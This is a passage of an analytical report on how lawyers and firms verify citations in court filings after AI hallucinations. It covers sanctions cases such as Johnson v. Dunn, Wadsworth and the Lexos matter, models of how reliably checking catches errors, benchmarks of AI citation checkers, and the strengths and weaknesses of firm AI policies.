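Lunsford checked less because a first reviewer existed. Cranford had sent the final draft to two partners for approval and got no corrections, which could easily look like confirmation that the citations were sound. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the tendency to do less when others could act instead.

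The lawyers gave these accounts to a judge who was about to decide their punishment, so they had a reason to say they had relied on a colleague rather than admit they hadn't bothered to check. Lunsford's admission is more believable because it didn't help him. Many lawyers in Charlotin's database worked alone, so people also skip the check when they have no colleague to rely on. The two cases therefore show how shared responsibility can fail, but not how often extra names reduce checking.

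Suppose that each person who checks a brief has a 60% chance of catching a particular misrepresented authority. If five people check independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the checks are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the error gets through |
|---|---|
| Five people each check every brief, independently | 1% |
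| One person checks every brief | 40% |
| Five people each check one brief in five, chosen separately | 53% |
| Five people all check the same one brief in five | 80% |
| Five people each assume that another has checked | 100% |

In the third row, each person has only a 12% chance of catching the error, because they check a fifth of the briefs and catch 60% of the errors in those they check. Five such people together are less likely to catch it than one person who always checks. To match that person, each of the five would have to check at least 28% of the briefs.

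The fourth row shows what happens when the five people's choices are linked. This is likely if they all check only when they notice the same warning sign, such as an odd-looking citation, because a brief that looks normal will then get past everyone. Cooper corrected the earlier citation because it was visibly incomplete. The citations in the July brief looked complete to him, so he did not look them up.

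A second check adds even less when the authority is fabricated, because looking up a case that does not exist will almost always reveal the problem. If one lookup catches 98% of fabrications, a second independent lookup reduces the share that gets through from 2% to 0.04%, which is a tiny gain compared with that from the first lookup.

### Every signer, one checker or the supervisor

Courts have mostly put the duty to check a filing on everyone who signs it. The US District Court for the District of Wyoming did so in *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), after three lawyers signed a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. Rudwin Ayala had uploaded a draft to his firm's own AI tool and asked it to add case law. His supervisor, Michael Morgan, had suggested one point for the filing, and the local counsel, Taly Goody, had contributed nothing. Apparently neither received a copy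 before Ayala filed it with all three electronic signatures.

Morgan and Goody said that they had trusted Ayala's experience and reputation. The court answered that making no inquiry is never reasonable, however good the colleague. It also said the fake citations looked wrong on their face, because they lacked page references and gave only the year instead of the required full date. The court revoked Ayala's permission to appear in the case and fined him $3,000. It fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each, but said that "some inquiry" by either of them might have made it a closer call, so a signer may not have to repeat the whole check personally.

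In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research, LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma held that Rule 11 responsibility extends to every lawyer on record for the client, including those who did not sign the filings. Harrison Howie had signed eleven filings that together contained 28 false or misleading citations, half of them to cases that do not exist. He said he had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and that it had changed his citations. The holding also covered Sach Oliver, the supervising partner, and Gary Buckles, the local counsel, who had joined the case "as a favor" and never reviewed the filings. According to Robinson's summary, the drafter paid $3,000, a lawyer on record who had not signed paid $2,000, and a signer who had not reviewed the work paid $1,000.

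The wider rule prevents a supervisor from avoiding Rule 11 by letting a junior sign alone. If only signers were answerable, the supervisor would still have a duty to supervise, but breaching that duty usually leads to discipline rather than a sanction in the case. The Oklahoma court's reading has some basis in the text of Rule 11, which covers later arguing from a paper as well as signing it, and two of the lawyers who had not drafted the filings had continued to rely on them.

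Judges agree less about local counsel. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

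In January the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) dealt with two lawyers who had signed the same filing. One belonged to a firm that had recently brought in the other as local counsel. The lawyer from that firm had to pay $4,000. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the judge told the local counsel to share his own firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group. In a Mississippi case that FindLaw describes, the out-of-state lawyers paid $2,500 and $3,500 and the resident lawyers paid $1,000 each. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* notes, however, that an Oregon court in *Couvrette* separately found that local counsel had committed a wilful violation.

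Leniency towards local counsel is partly fair, because they usually come in late and did not create the error. But it also weakens the check, because local counsel who are penalized less for coming in late have less reason to insist on seeing a draft early, and the lead firm has less reason to send one. Cooper also got his drafts on the due date, but Robinson still fined him.

A second option is to name one checker, which removes the uncertainty about who is doing the job. In the Lexos and Butler Snow cases, this would have helped only if the checker had been someone other than the person whose work was being checked. On the Lexos team, Seth had "ultimate responsibility" for reviewing and finalizing both briefs, but he had also written them, and only he knew about the use of ChatGPT. Butler Snow's convention likewise assigned each citation to the person who had added it.

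The third option is to make the supervisor alone responsible. Supervisors control staffing and deadlines, so they can make sure someone has time to check and prevent positions like Doell's. But they tend not to work closely with the sources. Lunsford read the headings and Joe read nothing. In the Alabama case, the error itself came from a supervisor. This rule would also have released Cranford from the duty to check, although Cranford was the last person to handle the citations before filing and the best placed to notice new ones.

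### Juniors who follow orders

Model Rule 5.2 covers someone in the position of Cranford or Doell. A lawyer must follow the profession's rules even when acting on someone else's orders, but a subordinate does not break them by following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. For example, a junior lawyer might reasonably accept a partner's view that a remote connection to the other side does not create a conflict of interest.

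Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, so its existence is not an arguable question. A junior lawyer might instead argue that it was reasonable to treat a partner's additions as already checked. Cranford's group believed something close to this, and Manasco gave it no weight. Butler Snow's general counsel told her that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even when it comes from a senior colleague.

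Rule 5.2 governs discipline and does not provide a defence under Rule 11. Robinson nevertheless treated Doell much as the first half of the rule would, holding him responsible despite his instructions but considering them when she set the penalty. Doell had a limited task on someone else's brief, whereas Cranford drafted, signed and filed both motions himself, and nobody had told him to leave the additions alone.

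A court can also examine the conduct of the supervisor and the supervised lawyer in the same proceeding. In a New York case that FindLaw publishes, the judge ordered a lawyer and the lawyer's firm, through its managing or supervising attorney, to explain why they should not face sanctions over papers allegedly written with AI. The order cited Rules 5.1 and 5.2, along with several others.

Even if judges rarely punish juniors for breaching a duty to check the work, the duty is useful because it gives them a polite reason to look up a partner's citations. A junior can say "I have to check these because I'm signing" without accusing the partner of anything.

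### Does shared responsibility waste effort?

One objection to making every signer responsible is the cost, which clients would be right to complain about. If a brief has 20 citations and each takes ten minutes to verify, one person needs three hours and twenty minutes. Five people need nearly 17 hours in total, and the last four would find almost no fabricated authorities that the first had missed.

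The opposite objection is that when everyone shares a duty, nobody performs it. The Kansas case supports this. Under decades of precedent, all five lawyers already had a personal, nondelegable duty to check, yet nobody checked. Adding a sixth signer would probably not have helped.

A signer can be responsible for a check without doing it personally, which weakens both objections. One person who did not add the citations can open every source, and each signer can ask who did the check and what it covered before allowing their name to go on the brief. Asking takes minutes, and everyone remains answerable if the answer is wrong. It is not settled whether this would satisfy Rule 11. The Wyoming court's remark about a "closer call" suggests that it would help, and so does the *Braun* decision that Castel discussed, in which a junior lawyer escaped sanctions after relying on specific assurances.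 But Robinson wrote that each signer had to make a reasonable inquiry into the authorities, and a judge could decide that a colleague's word is not enough.

In Alabama, this arrangement would have meant Cranford looking up the five citations Reeves had added. Reeves's changes to the first motion were marked, so the four new cases were easy to see. His changes to the second came back as plain text, so Cranford would have had to compare the two versions to find the new citation. In Kansas, Doell could have done the check, since he was already going through Seth's draft, but he would have needed instructions to do it, permission to challenge a lawyer with 30 years' experience, and time. Robinson observed that Seth's family emergency would have been good cause for an extension, and as far as she could tell, none of the Lexos lawyers had discussed asking for one.

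## Deciding what to check and how thoroughly

If a partner had told Doell to "check the citations", he could have obeyed and still missed most of the errors in the Lexos brief. A lookup would have exposed *Hockett*, which does not exist, but most of the other ten problems involved real decisions that any legal database would have found. A checker therefore needs to know which comparisons to make. For a brief there are five:

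1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the quotation?
3. Does the cited page support the statement?
4. Is the source still good law?
5. Do statements about the evidence match the case record?

### Checking an authority

To confirm that a cited case exists, the checker looks up the volume and page and makes sure the names, court and year match. Searching for the name alone isn't enough. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) in *Johnson v. Dunn* describes five citations that Reeves took from ChatGPT, three of which used the names of real cases. *United States v. Baker* was an appeal about a criminal sentence, but a different case appeared at the cited page. The only *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* the judge could find was a traffic case from 1939, but the motion gave the year as 2021.

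The lookup takes a minute or two and catches nearly every fabricated case, but Liu and colleagues note that commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener, a free nonprofit database, lacks some decisions, so a real case can look fake.

A reviewer can check a quotation by searching the opinion for the exact words. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real filing that attributed the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The case exists and the citation was correct, but the sentence is not in the opinion. A text search finds such an error quickly, but it won't reveal that a genuine quotation comes from a dissent or from a passage describing an argument the court goes on to reject.

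Many citations include a pinpoint, the page the writer relies on. Checking that a citation supports the writer's claim means reading that page, and usually enough around it to know what the court decided. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court emphasized in *Blackwell v. Eskin* that people suing for defamation must show exactly what the defamatory statement said. *Blackwell* is real, but Liu and colleagues report that it contains nothing on that point. This check takes the longest and depends on judgment, so a tired or hurried reader can get it wrong. Many filers skip it. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

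A case can pass all these checks and still be useless because a later court overruled it or a legislature changed the law. One brief in Liu and colleagues' dataset cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a 2004 decision, and notes that the court vacated the judgment on rehearing the same year. Without that note, a checker would still find a real case with the right words on the right page. Commercial databases attach warnings to such decisions, so checking usually takes a minute, plus reading time when there is a warning, but CourtListener has no such warnings. AI tools can also state outdated law with high confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong? (2026)* tested models on Indian law and found high-confidence errors in up to 31.7% of answers where the law had recently changed, such as through the 2018 amendments to a statute on enforcing contracts.

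A case may not apply even if the check finds no problems with it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists jurisdiction, the type of court and the stage of the lawsuit among the factors that determine whether an authority supports a claim.

### Checking the evidence

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt over a brief in the murder appeal of Oscar Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, Reuters).

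The brief described testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the court's order lists these separately from false testimony that the brief attributed to other people, including Danny Stanton's supposed claim that Sandoval had threatened him. A checker could have exposed the invented officers in minutes by searching the transcript for their names. A search for Stanton would presumably have found him, so the checker would also have had to read his testimony to learn that he never made that claim.

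Aarons admitted that he had not verified the facts or the law. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. The court fined him $5,000, referred him to the disciplinary board, struck all the briefs and appointed a public defender for Sandoval.

In the Alabama case, Cranford didn't normally check the citations in his supervisors' revisions, but he did check the facts, so he might well have caught an invented witness. He told Judge Manasco that he usually knew the case's history better than his supervisors did.

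A factual statement in a brief takes a few minutes to check if the brief cites the transcript page. Omissions from an AI summary are much harder to find, because there is no statement to look up and someone has to know the whole transcript. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats omissions and unsupported claims as separate problems and aims to point out both to a human reader. Lunsford's team at Butler Snow had met the same problem when a court-reporting company offered it free AI summaries of depositions. He recalled "equal parts amazement and concern", and said it was immediately clear that nobody could rely on the summaries when drafting.

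### How often the tools err

The usual baseline for legal products comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that search real legal documents before answering. According to Demir's summary, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. These errors included wrong answers, answers that their sources did not support, and invented cases.

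Vendors have changed their products since, and neither Demir nor Liu and colleagues retested them, so the current rate could be quite different. The vendors' marketing is little help in estimating it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Lexis's promise that its AI can survey the law of all fifty states "in minutes" and notes that the company gives few technical details.

The trend is clearer for ordinary chatbots. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If each brief has 40 citations, a 1.23% rate means about one false citation in every two briefs, and a 6.57% rate means two or three per brief.

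These figures cover only cases that don't exist or whose names don't match the reference. The researchers modelled their requests on filings in which courts had found false citations, so everyday requests may produce fewer of them. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.1.

Demir's October 2026 experiment tested whether models can identify what a cited case supports. He gave them 5,314 passages from court opinions, each missing its description of a cited case, and asked them to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the right description with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. The six text-generating models still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those passages. All six were small or cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models might do better. But the situation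 is realistic, since lawyers with weak arguments often ask for support that does not exist.

### Tests of automated checkers

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested whether AI can find the kinds of errors it makes. For one, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of what a case had decided and checked each by hand. The AI agents being tested could search CourtListener and the web, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt.

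The agent that found the most errors ran on GPT-5 and caught 84% of them, compared with 58% when GPT-5 had to answer without searching. It caught every non-existent case and every mismatched name, 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated decisions, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. However, only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted or known error. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct.

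Missing data caused some of the failures. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash about two-thirds, apparently because weaker models treated a missing entry as proof that the citation was fake.

Verma removed this obstacle by giving models the text of the cited source, or just the cited page when the citation had a pinpoint. He took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, assumed they were correct, and altered them in ways that were progressively harder to spot. The table shows the share of altered citations that 14 model configurations caught.

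| What Verma changed | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the case with an unrelated one | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Replaced it with another case from the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Changed only the page number | 37–61% | 52–83% |

A wrong page number is often a harmless slip in practice, but it makes a good test because the case and general topic stay the same, so a model can find the error only by comparing the statement with the cited page. In one example, the original citation supported a rule about reading statements in context. Verma changed the page number to that of a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and justified this with a sentence about context that was not on the page.

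About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with an invented reason of this kind, often that the page "expressly states" the point. A lawyer who reads the model's explanation instead of the page would find it reassuring. When a missed citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of these false quotations.

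Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and to judge the specific page, not the topic. With these instructions, GPT-5 caught 91% of wrong pages in briefs, up from 77%, but it also wrongly flagged 23% of sound citations, up from 14%. Newer models may do better on both measures, but Verma's preliminary tests suggest that confusions between closely related cases are even harder to detect than wrong pages.

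### Why existence is easier to automate than support

Software can check whether a cited case exists without considering what the brief argues. It looks up the volume and page and compares the case names. Its errors usually come from gaps in the database, and a person can resolve them by checking another database.

Developers can test a lookup tool against a list of real cases, but to test a tool that checks support, they first have to decide whether each cited page supports its statement. Lawyers argue by analogy, so a page can support a statement without repeating any of it, and sharing all its vocabulary doesn't mean the page supports it. Experts also sometimes disagree about whether a citation is sound. Verma had three legal analysts all judge ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs, and they were unanimous on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs.

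So software currently does best at the check that was already cheap for people, and reading the page remains the main expense.

### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj (2025) challenges the common claim that generative AI will make legal practice much cheaper, arguing that the cost of checking its output could cancel out much of the benefit. In a passage that Xira quotes, he says that assessing AI's net value requires subtracting the cost of manual checking from the time and money AI saves. More important output needs more checking. According to Above the Law, he concludes that lawyers underestimate the cost of checking and that AI's net value is therefore "grossly overestimated".

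Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that Yuvaraj offers no robust new evidence, and that firms use AI for parts of a file and don't need it to help with everything. Leigh Vickery accepts more of the argument in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), but distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to check, from core legal work, which takes much more. For example, a lawyer might save an hour on a routine letter but no time on a brief.

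Another problem with the paradox is that lawyers who research by hand also have to read the cases. If a lawyer would have spent four hours reading them anyway, those hours shouldn't count against AI. Only the extra work should, such as chasing cases that don't exist, reading irrelevant ones and repairing the argument afterwards. AI can still save time on searching and drafting, but lawyers can't safely skip the reading.

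Yuvaraj's point is stronger if AI also increases the amount of reading. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Less famous cases are harder to verify, and a lawyer is less likely to know them already. Nobody has settled how these effects balance out. That would require timing lawyers on complete briefs, including the time they spend checking.

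### What a full audit involved

The aftermath of *Johnson v. Dunn* gives a sense of how much effort full checking takes. Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review the team's earlier work. Morgan Lewis assigned 28 lawyers, who verified the roughly 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and Butler Snow submitted the results twelve days after the sanctions hearing. Butler Snow's own lawyers reviewed the same filings, and neither firm found further fabrications.

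If each citation took ten minutes to check, the Morgan Lewis review would have taken 400 hours, or about 14 hours per lawyer. It produced no corrections, but Manasco cited the results when she decided not to suspend the sanctioned lawyers from practising in her district.

A Morgan Lewis partner declared that the review had found no real source that "did not bear on the proposition for which it was cited". Read literally, that is a looser standard than requiring each source to support the proposition, because a source can bear on a question without backing the lawyer's answer. The reviewers may have applied a stricter test than the wording suggests.

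### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose that AI drafts a brief with 20 statements about the evidence and 40 citations, 20 of which include a quotation. Every number in the table below is an assumption. Two have some basis in the research, and the rest are guesses for illustration. Two false cases in 40 is 5%, which is within the range that Liu and colleagues found for models since mid-2024. Verma's analysts agreed with the intended answer on 84% to 88% of citations, slightly above the 80% catch rate assumed for support.

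| Check | Time | Errors of this kind in the draft | Share caught | Errors left in the whole brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | – | – | – | 11.0 |
| Source exists | 40 × 1 min = 40 min | 2 | 98% | 9.0 |
| Quotation matches | 20 × 2 min = 40 min | 2 | 95% | 7.1 |
| Page supports statement | 40 × 6 min = 4 h | 4 | 80% | 3.9 |
| Still good law | 40 × 1 min = 40 min | 1 | 90% | 3.0 |
| Evidence matches record | 20 × 3 min = 1 h | 2 | 90% | 1.2 |

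The full check takes seven hours and leaves about one error, usually a citation that doesn't quite support its statement. The existence check catches nearly three errors per hour and the support check fewer than one, so a lawyer short of time will be tempted to drop the support check. That cuts the work to three hours but leaves more than four errors. These catch rates hold only if the checker is as alert for the fortieth citation as for the first, which is optimistic when errors are rare.

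### Full checking, sampling and risk-based checking

The same assumptions allow a comparison of cheaper approaches.

| Approach | Time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Every check on everything | 7 h | 1.2 |
| Every check on a random quarter of the brief | 1 h 45 min | 8.6 |
| Everything except support | 3 h | 4.4 |
| Support checked only for the 20 most important citations | 5 h | 2.8 |
| Support checked only where software raises a flag | 4 h 10 min | 1.5 |

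Sampling is a poor way to correct a brief, because it leaves errors in the part nobody checked. It is better for deciding whether to trust a draft. If nine of a draft's 40 citations are bad, a random ten will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and the lawyer can then check the rest. If only one is bad, the chance drops to 25%.

Sampling is also weak when errors cluster. If Butler Snow had asked for a random tenth of the team's citations, it would have had a 41% chance of seeing at least one of Reeves's five errors. With a random tenth of the filings, the chance would have been only 19%, because all five errors were in two motions.

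Risk-based checking spends more time where errors are likely or would do the most damage. Checking the 20 most important citations leaves 2.8 errors if the errors are spread evenly, but fewer if the lawyer can guess where they are. Obvious candidates are citations added late from ChatGPT, little-known cases and recently amended laws. The type of source can matter too. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found errors in 66.9% of models' references to precedents but only 14.8% of their references to statutes.

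The last row of the table uses Verma's results for GPT-5 on briefs with the stricter instructions. The software would flag about 12 of the 40 citations, most of them false alarms, and a lawyer would read the cited pages for those 12. This would save nearly three hours compared with full checking and leave only slightly more errors. But the estimate assumes that real misrepresentations are as easy to detect as Verma's wrong page numbers. With his figures for court opinions, the software would catch 69% of the support errors instead of 91%, and about 2.2 errors would remain in the brief. The estimate also assumes that the lawyer reads the page and ignores the model's explanation.

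How much risk to accept depends on how bad a missed error is compared with an unnecessary check. Demir tested this by accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. When he counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all items to a person.

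The signer of a court filing has little freedom to check it less thoroughly. Demir cites *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, for the principle that lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite. A lawyer who reads only the 12 flagged pages has not verified the authorities on the other 28. Partial checking is easier to defend for an internal memo or an early draft. In a filing, software flags are more useful after someone has read all 40 pages, when they can show which 12 deserve a second reader.

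## Writing a policy that changes what people do

The head of a large law firm cannot read every page that its lawyers cite, so managers have to rely on people to follow rules without supervision. Several firms and two judges' offices already had such rules when false citations or quotations went out, and the people in charge had to explain what had gone wrong.

### What managers owe

Model Rule 5.1 requires managers to make reasonable efforts, and those efforts must go into measures that could work. The ABA's ethics committee wrote in Opinion 512 that managers must create "effective measures" to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules, in a passage that the US District Court for the District of Kansas quoted in the Lexos case. The committee suggested training on how generative AI works, what it can and cannot do, and how to keep client information secure.

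How much effort is reasonable depends partly on the firm's size. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* notes that resources and risks may differ between small and large firms. Seth, who wrote the faulty Lexos brief, worked with one paralegal, so nobody would expect him to run an AI committee, but he could have kept a list of his citations and ticked off each one after opening the case. Butler Snow, which had more than 400 lawyers according to retired judge Ralph Artigliere's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025), did set up an AI committee.

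Most of the policies in the court record ban AI or require permission to use it, training in its risks, or a check before filing. Many firms combine several of these. The record is a biased test of all four because it omits the false citations that a policy prevented, but it shows how each one can fail.

### Banning AI

Buether Joe, the Texas firm in the Lexos case, did not allow its lawyers to use AI platforms. A ban is easy to write and understand, and Doell, the firm's associate, swore that he had obeyed it. Nothing in the court's order contradicts him, so the ban may well have worked inside the firm. But it did not bind Seth, who belonged to a different firm, and his ChatGPT citations reached the court in a filing that carried the names of three Buether Joe lawyers.

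The ban may even have made those lawyers less careful. Judge Robinson understood them to believe that a strict ban left them with no further obligation to check. That belief would be wrong even if nobody on the case had used AI, since people also misquote cases and cite the wrong page.

Robinson noted that Joe, the managing partner, had told her nothing about how the firm enforced the ban. She wrote that a "mere prohibition" without training, enforcement or a verification procedure did not assure her that the same thing wouldn't happen again, particularly if the firm filed more briefs with outside lawyers. She ordered Joe to introduce specific procedures to ensure the authorities in the firm's filings were accurate, and to file a description of those procedures by 28 February 2026. She also strongly encouraged him to make training and verification compulsory for everyone at the firm.

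Seth had offered the court a ban of his own, promising never again to use AI to find cases or quotations and to tell his employees and contractors not to either. "Respectfully, this is insufficient," Robinson replied. She explained that Seth's mistakes were using a tool he did not understand and failing to check its output, and that his promise addressed neither. He had to file his own procedures by the same date.

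### Asking for permission

In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* decision, Butler Snow's general counsel warned all of the firm's lawyers by email that AI output can look well researched and logical while being "wholly inaccurate". The email also required anyone who wanted to use the technology for research to get written permission from the head of their practice group, and then to check the results fully by traditional methods.

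Lunsford, who led the group in the Alabama case, told the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama that he had never received a request. That could mean nobody was using AI, or that people were using it without asking. His deputy, Reeves, had been using AI products since about March 2024. Reeves began with questions about diet, family trips and colleges for his son, then used them for work, looking up a witness's background and surveying prison policies. By the time he asked ChatGPT for case law, he knew about the firm's restriction and ignored it.

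A permission rule relies on people to report themselves, and those most likely to do so are probably the careful ones, who would have checked anyway. Asking for permission also takes time. Reeves returned one of his two sets of revisions at 2:45 on a Sunday morning, when he could hardly have expected a quick answer. The rule also exempted the heads of practice groups.

The more useful half of the policy was the full check, but it applied only to AI results. Cranford, who signed and filed the motions, did not know they contained any. In January 2025 the firm gave its lawyers CoCounsel, an AI tool from the research service Westlaw, and required the responsible lawyer to verify everything it produced. That rule also worked only if the lawyer knew where the text came from. Judge Manasco's order mentions no rule at the time that required someone to look up every citation in every filing. Lunsford's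 group often reused passages from its earlier briefs, and Manasco concluded that Lunsford did not require his team to do or verify fresh research for each case.

After the errors came to light, Butler Snow told the court that it would require someone to review all the legal authority in any document before it goes to a court, and to confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

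### Training

Training helps people who don't know about the risk. Seth told the Kansas court that he was a novice with ChatGPT and only later became fully aware that it invents cases, so a short course might have prevented his mistake. Reeves would have learned nothing new from one. Some of his colleagues had published articles about the dangers of AI in legal work, including Lynette Potter, whose name Cranford mistakenly put on the second faulty motion.

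The Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell had a more thorough programme. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, co-head of its restructuring group, apologized to the judge for errors that included AI hallucinations (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026).

In Sullivan & Cromwell's letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), Dietderich described the firm's safeguards. Lawyers there cannot use generative AI until they complete two training modules, and the firm tracks and verifies completion. In the training, the firm tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and warns that failing to verify AI output breaks firm policy. The office manual repeats the instruction. Dietderich wrote that whoever prepared the motion had not followed these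 policies, but he did not explain why.

The firm could therefore show who had finished the course, but the letter mentions no comparable record of whether anyone had checked a particular brief. A lawyer can pass both modules and still skip the check when busy, yet completed courses are a tempting measure of compliance because they are easy to count.

### Checking before filing

Sullivan & Cromwell also had a separate process for reviewing citations, whether or not AI produced them. It missed the AI errors and others that seemed to be at least partly human. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the problem. Dietderich listed corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion, including changes to case numbers, page references and quotations. The firm then reread its other filings in the case and listed another 21 paragraphs to correct in five documents. It described nearly all of these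 errors as clerical or minor and did not believe that AI had caused them.

This is the most worrying failure in the record for anyone who hopes a second review will solve the problem. But the letter does not say who did the review, how long they had or whether they opened the cases. A reviewer who checks only the format of citations would miss every false quotation, while one who reads the cited pages would catch most of them, though fewer late at night in an emergency. So the case shows that having a review process is not enough, but not which kind of review failed.

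People can also skip the review altogether. In October 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, admitted that their staff had used AI to help prepare faulty court orders. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges said the orders had not gone through the usual review in their chambers, the small offices where clerks and interns draft and the judge decides (GigaLaw, *Two Federal Judges Admit Using AI to Prepare 'Error-Ridden' Orders*, 2025).

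Wingate (2025) was answering questions about a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a judge can issue quickly to prevent harm while a case continues. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was also urgent. Two examples don't prove that haste caused the errors, but people have the best excuse for skipping or rushing a check when the work is urgent.

Judge Wingate's chambers now require an independent review of every draft opinion and "printed verification" of each cited case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. Judge Neals set up several levels of review and banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI. The ban is less promising than the added review. Neals had blamed a law student intern whose school, he said, already strictly prohibited using AI in internships, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders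 Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported, so the student had already broken one ban. An intern may take a judge's rule more seriously than a distant law school's, but the extra review would still help if someone ignored it.

### When the document protects the firm

Butler Snow's policy did not keep the fake cases out of court, but it helped the firm avoid a sanction. Manasco found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and had increased its efforts afterwards, and she saw no evidence that the firm itself had acted in bad faith. But the policy counted against Reeves, whose conduct she considered worse because he had ignored so many warnings and controls.

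Artigliere reads the order as offering "institutional protection" to firms that put AI policies into practice in good faith, even though he says Butler Snow's safeguards "proved worthless" once individual lawyers disregarded them. If other courts take this approach without looking closely at how firms carry out their policies, a firm could get most of the legal benefit from a good policy it never enforces.

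Rule 11 makes that harder, because by default a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that an earlier version of the rule applied only to the individual signer, and the 1993 amendments extended it to firms. Butler Snow avoided this default only because Manasco could not apply Rule 11 to discovery motions. The firm had not disputed that she could sanction it under Rule 11, and had asked only for a modest penalty. If the motions had not concerned discovery, the firm might have had to share the penalty despite its policy.

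Judges don't always apply the default. Robinson fined four lawyers in the Lexos case but none of their firms, and she didn't discuss joint responsibility in her order.

Sharing a small fine may not change much anyway. Suppose a firm files 1,000 briefs a year and a proper check costs $200 per brief, or $200,000 in total. Without the check, ten briefs would contain a fabricated case and courts would notice five. Even if the check stopped all ten, it would pay for itself only if each of those five would have cost the firm at least $40,000. If the written policy protects the firm completely, checking saves the firm nothing in penalties. If the firm must pay $5,000 each time, the penalty in *Mata*, checking saves it only $25,000 a year.

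If these hypothetical numbers are roughly right, a firm would need other reasons to pay for checking, such as the fear of losing clients. But clients don't always leave. Artigliere cites reports that Alabama had paid Butler Snow more than $40 million since 2020. At the sanctions hearing, a lawyer from the state attorney general's office said the office was very concerned, but that Lunsford remained its "counsel of choice". Manasco wrote that fines and reprimands have little effect when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer on.

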